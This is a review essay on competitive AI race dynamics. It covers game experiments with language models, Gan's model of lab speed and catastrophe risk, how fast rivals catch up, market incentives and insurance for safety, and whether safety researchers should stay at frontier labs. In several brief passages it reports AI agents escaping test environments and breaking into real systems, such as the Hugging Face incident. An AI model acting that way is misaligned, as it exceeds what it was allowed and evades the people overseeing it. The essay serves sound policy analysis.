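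In races with three to five players, some models' choices varied with their position. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were closer, at 84% and 87%. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as keen on risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that those leaders were ahead because they had often played Unsafe.

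Replacing the most cautious of six such descriptions with the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used one of these models to help plan its strategy might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude it had written into the instructions.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story changed how often it chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. The larger models may have done better, but the study does not show this.

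### From players to developers

The human experiment cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the size of the risk. A comparison group that played alone for a fixed target would help separate the wish to beat a rival from the wish to earn more.

The stakes differ in kind as well as in size. Players risked only a few pounds of their own money, whereas the main worry about AI developers is that they put other people at risk. Players might be more careful if they were risking a stranger's money instead, or less careful because they had nothing to lose themselves. Real developers can also talk to one another, hire lawyers and build a reputation, and their decisions pass through boards and safety teams. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for mostly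 assuming that the winner takes all and for neglecting the social setting. For example, developers can share safety benchmarks or test systems jointly.

Role-playing games include more of that setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which participants acted out races between companies, between companies with state backing and between states. Cooperation proved difficult, and racing could lead companies to ignore or minimise safety. These exercises allow negotiation and politics, but they lack the controlled comparisons of a laboratory game, and participants may race because they think they are supposed to.

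The simpler games suggest a specific pattern to look for. If developers behave like the participants, a lab should become more likely to cut a safeguard soon after it sees a rival cut one, even if its own view of the danger has not changed. Being behind should matter too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

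## How much rivalry speeds up AI labs, and what one lab achieves by slowing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a mathematical model to compare how fast AI labs move with and without competition. Nobody can make that comparison in the real industry, and the experiment with human players had no group that played without a rival. In the model, three labs race through what may be the most dangerous stretch of AI development. Gan calculates how fast they would go if finishing early won them nothing extra, if each lab took full account of the danger it created, or if a common rule bound them all.

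### From computing power to risk

In the model, a lab's capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. At 0 its AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time in between the takeoff period. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and keeps the same division throughout. Capability grows at the rate

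dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the lab's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the computing power to advance twice as fast. The factor φ(F) represents AI's help with AI research, which makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same computing power.

The danger at any moment is

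λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

where h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. Gan assumes that a lab spending 5% of its computing power on safety adds about 1.03 to S each year, which cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

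Slowing down therefore has two opposite effects on danger. Labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at each level. With Gan's main numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the danger more than the extra time raises it. If safety research produced no knowledge, slower development would be more dangerous, and even a rule shared by all labs would not slow them down.

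The racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The last three months account for half the capability scale and three quarters of the cumulative hazard.

The common rule sets one research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. That level is 0.06% of computing power for capability research. The computing power used for research would still grow, because the total keeps doubling, and by the end it would exceed all the computing power the lab had at the start. Under this rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 5.8%. Under a milder rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

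### What a lab wants in return for waiting a month

At the end of the period, each lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business and the prize. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

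Suppose the three labs are level and one considers arriving a month later. It would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff through impatience (the ordinary discount on later money) and 2.5% through worse odds of winning. The delay would also make a catastrophe less likely. If a month's delay by every lab would lower H by V, a delay by one lab lowers it by only V/3, because each lab creates a third of the danger. Lowering H by 0.01 raises a lab's expected payoff by about 1%. To cover both losses, V/3 must be at least 2.75%, so the lab waits only if V is at least 8.25%.

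A common rule delays all the labs together. No lab's odds change, and the labs get the whole safety benefit, so a V of 0.25% is enough.

For N labs, the value of V at which a racing lab will accept another month is

V = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own. The first term is impatience, the second is the hazard externality and the third is the contest for the prize. In Gan's main case they are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%.

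Another month's delay adds less to safety when the labs are already slow, so they slow down only until V has fallen to the required level:

| | V required | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
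| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### How much the contest explains

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls by 42 points, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by the remaining 27, or 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

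The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. Because of the externality, a lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. This has little effect without the contest, because the lab then has little to gain by accepting more danger. Neither force comes close to producing a 50% research share by itself, so the 91% figure shouldn't be quoted without the 39%.

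The answer also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| V required by a racing lab | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the fall in risk due to the contest, if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
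| The same, if the hazard externality goes first | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous case, the hazard externality explains more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. A legislator who could make only one change would then do more good by making labs liable for the harm they cause one another than by making the prize depend less on speed.

### Where the numbers come from

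Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, and calculates the 69 months and the 5.8%. The assumed figures come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research.

Gan then chooses κ so that self-interested labs will pick that 50% share, rather than measuring it from what past leads between companies were worth. The model therefore attributes to the contest all the speed that impatience and the hazard externality can't explain, including any that really has another cause, such as the wish to earn more from customers. The results are also sensitive to κ. If a head start helped half as much, labs would put 8% into research, take 29 months and run a 49% risk. If it helped twice as much, they would put in 95%, the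 most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

Labs may also move fast because their leaders think the danger is small. The model assumes that every lab believes the 75% figure. If that figure were below about 11.8%, no value of κ would fit, because impatience and the hazard externality would already push labs past a 50% research share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were between 5% and 10%, though a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than these general estimates suggest. A lab whose leaders believed those estimates might move just as fast even if there were no prize for being first.

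The model also fails to fit when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so a lab avoids more of it by finishing sooner. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose a 50% share would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. This is a problem because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps κ at its original value instead of refitting it, labs with a short takeoff race at the maximum, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90% of the gap. The contest's importance therefore depends less on the length of the takeoff than the 50% share does.

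Safety research may also be less productive than Gan assumes. If the rate of learning is three quarters of what Gan assumes, labs race at the maximum and the risk is 89%. At half the assumed rate, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same share.

### One lab slows down

Gan next fixes one lab's research share at a low level and lets the other two respond. Without this restraint, all three labs choose 50%, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and the risk is 75%.

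| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Careful lab's chance of the prize | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |

One lab's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everybody.

Most of that reduction comes from the careful lab's own slowdown. If it slowed to 0.06% and its rivals carried on as before, the risk would fall from 75% to 61%, because Gan attributes a third of the danger to each lab. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only another 4 points.

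The rivals respond a little because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they are still racing each other. A month's head start is worth about 2.3% of a rival's expected payoff, compared with 2.5% before, so the V it requires falls only from 8.25% to about 7.5%. The lower risk doesn't itself change how careful the rivals are, because it raises the value of everything they might own in the same proportion.

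Slowing to 0.06% reduces the careful lab's expected payoff by about a fifth and more than doubles each rival's. A promise by all three labs to keep to the low share would not last either, because each would gain by breaking it.

Rivals can also respond by speeding up. When one of three labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case is exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. With four labs, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than eight times the business. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. Gan also finds that rivals slow down in response to a large slowdown in the main case, but the effect is weak.

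### Rivals who can answer back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole period, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for cheating. When labs can respond to each other, one lab's restraint can achieve far more.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that one company can end a dangerous race by stopping permanently, if its rival sees this quickly and the company trusts the rival to be rational. If each company thinks it too likely that the other would never stop no matter what, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.

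*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models companies that can change speed at any time, and the outcome depends on the yearly risk from racing. Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's lowers them by 10%, and safety research moves half as fast as AI. If the risk is below 5% a year, only racing is stable. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are stable. Above 10%, only keeping to the safe pace is stable, because even a company whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

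In the middle range, a leader who slows down takes a risk, because the result depends on what the follower does after catching up. If the follower also slows down, both stay safe permanently, but if it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one numerical example, a leader whose attempt fails earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small compared with the fifth that Gan's careful lab gives up, partly because the leader can go back to racing.

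Hidden progress affects this bet only when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is low, no amount of openness makes companies keep to the safe pace. If it is high enough, companies can keep to that pace no matter how long they can hide their models. In between, they gain by cheating if they can hide their models for long enough. Gan's common rule has the same weakness, because a lab that secretly broke it would improve its odds of winning. Even with quick detection, racing remains an equilibrium in the moderate range, so an inspector's reports could make restraint possible but would not guarantee it.

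The two models also differ on which labs create the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends only on the most advanced system. A company in second place would then make nobody safer by slowing down, unless it was about to take the lead or its rival slowed in response. Gan's 14-point reduction from one lab's absence would mostly disappear under that assumption, because the other two labs would still be advancing the frontier. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A lab that is slightly behind can still lose control of its own system, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but the strongest systems are probably the most dangerous.

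### If every lab published everything

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of a common rule without being forced to if each published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because a lab that did more research would move all three labs forward. It would bring its own arrival closer by only a third as much as before, while still adding a third of the danger, so the ratio of its gain from speed to its share of the danger would be the same as the whole industry's.

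Real releases fall short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Labs also keep some research private, and they have a reason to hurry with that research. An open-weight model lets outsiders use the result of a lab's work, but its developer may already be training the next one. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out the harm that criminals could do with published capabilities.

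Partial openness can make rivals speed up. In Ding's model, a public safety warning can have this effect because it hints at a lab's progress without sharing the research behind it. If labs can also report confidentially to a narrower audience, rivals are less likely to speed up after each public warning, because some of the most advanced labs report confidentially instead.

Published findings would also reach other countries, a point Gan leaves out here. The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), notes that even if all of a country's labs obeyed a common rule, its government would still fear being overtaken by a foreign rival that had not slowed down.

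### More labs

In Gan's model, adding labs makes the race faster. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk, three would put in 50% and run a 75% risk, and four would put in the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk. The race speeds up because each extra lab is one more rival to take the prize from, and because each lab then takes into account a smaller share of the danger.

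These figures are based on the assumption that the industry is equally dangerous at a given speed however many labs it has. If each new lab adds its own danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, and labs may slow down as more enter. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that competition shifts resources from safety to speed, but their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies, whereas in Gan's model each new lab brings its own computing power. Their agreement despite this difference is some reason to believe the result. But Polborn, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, had earlier published a model (2025) in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The models agree that going from one developer to two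 is harmful, but it is less certain that merging five labs into four would help.

### More safety work, or costlier computing power

A regulator might require more safety work without limiting speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all the rest into capability research and nothing into serving customers, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. Labs would also speed up if they learned a quarter more from each month of safety research. If they kept to the old speed, the risk would fall to 63%, but the faster pace would raise it to 66%. Safety audits of the kind in the White House Accord of September 2026 could therefore lower the risk without slowing any lab down.

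*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) considers the price of computing power, which Gan leaves out. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance is proportional to the computing power it puts into performance, raised to the exponent β. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to the computing power it puts into safety, raised to the exponent α, divided by its performance raised to the exponent θ. Higher performance lowers these odds because a more capable system is harder to make safe.

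If α and β are both 0.5, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power therefore makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. If θ is lower, the higher price reduces safety research that would have more than offset the risk from better performance.

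Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that limiting resources can backfire, but they find that this depends on the size of the market. More resources per company always bring the technology sooner, but they reduce the risk on one side of a critical market size and increase it on the other. According to the University of Chicago, Dziuda suggested that policy should limit the number of competitors and support the rest, so that they can pursue both safety and speed.

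Jensen and colleagues argue that such support can do harm if it is small. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. But if a small subsidy goes to a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, the rivals may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for it. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers care only about beating one another. A developer that wanted powerful AI soon for its own sake might spend the money on speed even with no rival left. Jensen and colleagues could not prove these results in general, but checked them by computer for a range of values.

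## Whether being first pays, and whether care costs speed

Race models assume, usually without testing either assumption, that a developer gains by being ahead and loses ground by being careful. Gan, for example, did not measure what a head start was worth. Markets offer some direct evidence, but it covers ordinary sales and accidents much better than superintelligence or catastrophes.

### How a lead could sustain itself

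The first company to develop a technology can patent it or keep it secret, make switching costly for customers, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. A latecomer can use the pioneer's research without paying for it, see what customers want, and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite business research suggesting that the latecomer's advantages are often larger. They concede that being first in AI may not benefit a company at all, and say that companies would then be less likely to cut back on safety.

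AI developers have some reasons of their own to expect a lead to last. Revenue buys computing power, which helps them build better models. Computing power used to depend less on revenue. In 2024 OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development, roughly 150% of its revenue, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Investors covered the shortfall, so a lab that looked like a future leader could get computing power before its customers had paid for it. A leader also has more users to learn from. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, a newsletter article (Interconnects, 2026), suggests that closed labs, which let outsiders use their models but not download them, could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. A developer whose customers run the model on their own machines sees much less of that feedback.

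Researchers may prefer to work for the leading company, but they are hard to keep, and those who leave take a good deal of knowledge with them. California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed their chief executive.

AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead far more valuable. Suppose a follower always stays three months behind. The leader's system would be 19% more capable if capability doubled every year on some scale, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month. Google DeepMind's conflicting statements in October and November 2026 leave it unclear how much AI has sped up AI research so far.

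Most race models also have a finish line, after which the winner keeps the prize. Askell and colleagues think the case for a definite end to AI development is speculative, and suggest that companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In such a race, a company would benefit from its lead only for as long as it stayed ahead.

### How quickly rivals catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

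Other tests give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would do on new work. Estimates differ even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, level with a closed model then nearly 10 months old. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts it almost level with GPT-4o, then 7 months old. Comparisons of released models also miss any lead a lab keeps private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026.

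A lab that withholds a dangerous ability may gain only a few months before anyone can download a model that has it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example from October 2026, when GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them.

Open-weight models also push down prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on a model ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Opus 5.5 scored 58. But six weeks later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Unless Artificial Analysis had changed the index, the closed labs had quickly widened the gap. Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up. Once they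 can do a task, its price falls steeply, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A lab can therefore keep making money from its lead if it keeps renewing it.

One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American agencies and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) answers in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after Anthropic had tightened its defences against distillation. 佘 also cites a statement by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, that the previous version's gains came from original design work. This is a good argument against the claim that all Chinese progress is copying. It doesn't show how much time copying saved, because Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or got around the defences. The two quiet months before Kimi's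 release could also mean that the defences worked for a while.

Leadership among the closed labs has changed too. In 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for the year, while Anthropic's was running at about $2 billion a year. Trout reports that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. By the 2026 figures given earlier, Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's. Google had also seemed to be behind until October, when, as 佘 notes, Gemini 4 Argon made it competitive again. OpenAI lost first place, but its revenue was still more than five times what it had expected for 2025. So far, this has not been a winner-take-all market.

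### What a month's delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until rivals match it (the figures are invented). If rivals need three months after the release to copy the model, delaying the release by a month also delays the copy by a month. The developer still earns the extra $3 billion, only later. But if rivals are doing their own research and will match the model three months after its planned release date regardless, a month's delay cuts the developer's lead to two months and its extra earnings to $2 billion.

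Distillation weakens the case for hurrying a release, since outsiders can train on a model's outputs only once they can use it. It also gives a lab a reason to keep its best model for internal use, where the public can't see what it does. Rivals' independent research makes waiting riskier. When Willison wrote in October, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, so OpenAI and Google could each expect the other to reach the next level soon without copying anybody.

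The labs' finances add to the pressure to move fast. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and argues that frontier labs must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. They also have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. A lab that must justify its valuation therefore has a reason to hurry even if no lab ever gains a permanent lead.

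### Safety that business customers pay for

Care would cost a developer less if customers paid for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lead to fines or a damaged reputation for the agencies, but cost the provider nothing directly.

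The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own before they all compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the agency adds. The cost would be a with perfect training and a + b with only basic training. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits an agency's business less well than the agency's own data.

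A safer model lowers the agencies' costs, so they will pay more for it. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though accidents cost it nothing.

Each agency adds data until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of the agency's data and A is how much its profit falls when its cost per sale rises. An agency counts the customers that lower costs would win from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers change agencies. With five agencies, β = 1 and fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency therefore chooses 53% more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

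But more competitors do not always bring more safety. Going from two agencies to five in this example lowers each one's safety level by 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents. The level can rise again when there are very many agencies, because one round of training by the provider benefits them all.

The provider may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the gain. If it gets half through a subscription fee, and ρ is 0.5, it uses a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies make up the difference, at greater expense, as long as they do any safety training themselves. Moving some of their existing liability to the provider would change only the fee, because the provider would pass the cost on. A minimum standard could raise safety, though a very strict one might make the model unprofitable to use or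 sell.

These results depend on identical agencies, an AI model that doesn't let one agency drive out the others, and fairly minor accidents. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and harm to outsiders affects the agencies' choices only if somebody makes them pay for it. Tsoy also assumes that safety training costs money but takes no time, and that it doesn't make the AI model less useful. Tsoy's analysis therefore gives a reason to expect spending on safety, but it doesn't show whether a provider would postpone a release when a rival was about to launch.

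Open-weight models could weaken this incentive. Tsoy calculates that an agency using one generally has a lower total safety level, because it gets no further safety training from a provider. Interconnects predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, the kind of ordinary work Tsoy describes.

### Accidents that cost a company no customers

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, sorts accidents by whom they hurt and by how large and rare they are:

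| | Victims are customers | Victims are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Someone follows bad advice from an AI model | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
| Rare, with losses above $100 million | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

Competition most clearly rewards developers for preventing small, frequent accidents that hurt customers. For example, AI models often hallucinate, or present false claims as fact, which annoys users and discourages banks from relying on AI for important work. A lab that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Even for accidents of this kind, Trout finds mixed results in economic theory. Companies take less care when customers cannot see how safe a product is. Competition can also reduce safety research that has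 a high fixed cost, because each company has fewer sales to spread that cost over.

Preventing a rare disaster brings no reliable commercial reward, because customers can't observe a small change in its likelihood. A start-up that must grow quickly to keep its investors may also fear falling behind more than a lawsuit that will probably never come. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question mentioned biased AI decisions as an example, the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that labs neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The survey is weak evidence for this because it recorded opinions, not what labs spend.

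Pollution is a useful comparison because it mostly hurts outsiders, people who aren't part of the company causing it. Trout reports one study that found more investment in pollution control where fewer companies dominated an industry, and later work that contradicted it. So it is uncertain whether competition generally makes companies less careful about harming outsiders.

Liability can make a company care about harm to outsiders if it has enough money to compensate them. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, but Trout thought in 2025 that doing so might bankrupt smaller developers, possibly including Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue has since grown to about four times that $20 billion. The leading labs are therefore better able to pay than they were, except for disasters that cost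 far more. Existing policies typically exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for each claim, so insurers have little reason to check how labs prevent catastrophes.

Trout proposes that governments require frontier labs to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer. Even if premiums were priced accurately, a lab would still weigh the expected cost of accidents against the gain from speed, so premiums alone would not stop a race. But an insurer doesn't mind which of its clients is ahead. It could refuse to cover a lab that skipped precautions and pay for safety research that helps all its clients, as American car insurers do through a joint research institute. No policy could compensate anyone for human extinction, however, and the insurer would have to judge dangers that nobody has yet experienced.

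### What markets, courts and regulators miss

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, explain why the usual incentives for safety may be too weak for AI. Buyers can reward safety only if they recognise it, and even a developer may not know how a complex model will fail. An overconfident company can therefore invest too little in safety without meaning to. Courts act after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Future generations cannot sue, and some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, have no single culprit. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move abroad to avoid strict national rules.

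Companies that would all prefer a more careful industry have a reason to cooperate. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that help: companies trust one another to take care, gain a lot if everyone does, lose little by being the only careful one, gain little by being the only careless one, and all expect to do badly if everyone is careless. A penalty for carelessness can also change the choice directly. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, where racing gains each developer 3 points, a 4-point penalty for racing would make holding back the better choice for both.

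Companies can also build trust by sharing safety research or letting outsiders inspect their work, while still competing on their products. Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. American nuclear operators have an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and observers generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful penalties.

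### Which harms competition makes worse

The argument that competition discourages care is weak for failures that customers often experience and can blame on a particular product. A lab that fixes them gains sales, so competition can make it more careful. For small harms to outsiders, the argument depends on the law. Developers may have a strong reason to take care if a copyright holder can identify and sue them, but they have no such reason when the person harmed cannot trace the harm.

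The argument is stronger for rare disasters that hit customers. A developer whose coding agent shut down a bank would lose business afterwards, but until then customers might not be able to tell that developer from a more careful rival.

The argument is strongest for rare, very large harms to outsiders, especially those that can happen before a lab has anything to sell. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, seven months after Trout gave a similar escape as an example. Customers could not have prevented this by choosing a more careful lab. OpenAI slowed its research afterwards, but a company can learn this way only from accidents it survives. Preventing such harms is also likely to take time, because a lab may have to extend its tests or postpone a training run.

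The commercial record gives labs some reason to think they could withstand a delay. Google fell behind and recovered, and OpenAI lost its lead in revenue but kept growing. However, labs act on what they expect to gain by being first, and Trout notes that their leaders describe human-level AI as a matter of humanity's survival. Someone who believes that will find even a month's delay hard to accept, even if the lead proves to be worth only a few months of extra sales.

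## Should safety-minded researchers stay in the race?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train new models at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

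The case for taking part anyway has four premises:

- Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not careful people join in.
- A careful leader is better than a careless one.
- Safety research needs the strongest models.
- People at the frontier have more influence over the industry's rules and habits.

Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet", in a passage that Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave AI development there to others.

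### What one more lab does to the race

Other developers would certainly carry on if Anthropic closed, but the argument for staying in the race also requires that one lab's presence hardly changes how dangerously the others behave. In Gan's model, however, a third lab that joins two racing ones adds 22 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a lab that enters for the sake of safety has to offset that increase. If a lab closed and its staff and chips went to its rivals, though, the race might slow much less than in the model, where a lab's computing power disappears with it.

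A hypothetical example shows how careful a newcomer has to be. Suppose two labs are racing, with a 30% risk of disaster. A third joins with a one-in-three chance of leading, and the added pressure raises the risk to 36% if either of the original labs leads. The overall risk stays at 30% only if the newcomer's own risk as leader is 18%, half that of its rivals. If its chance of leading is one in six, its own risk would have to be zero to keep the overall risk at 30%. Any safety research it shares with its rivals would lower the overall risk.

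Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to judge whether safety-minded researchers should stay in the race. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026) recounts that former OpenAI staff founded the company. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of the founding team had shown in 2019 that larger models improve predictably, and the team had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Their departure gave OpenAI a competitor but also deprived it of their help, so it isn't obvious whether AI would have advanced faster if they had stayed.

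At first, Anthropic tried to limit its effect on the race. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only after the best public models had come closer to matching it. It also generally did not publish its capability research. By the end of 2026, however, it was one of the leaders, and its rivals had to respond to its releases.

### Is the careful lab careful enough?

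The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+. OpenAI got a C, and both got a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The index grades policies, governance and disclosures, not accident rates. Still, the gap is small, given that the argument for staying in the race may require the careful lab to be twice as safe. PBS reported that both companies announced, about a week apart in summer 2026, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

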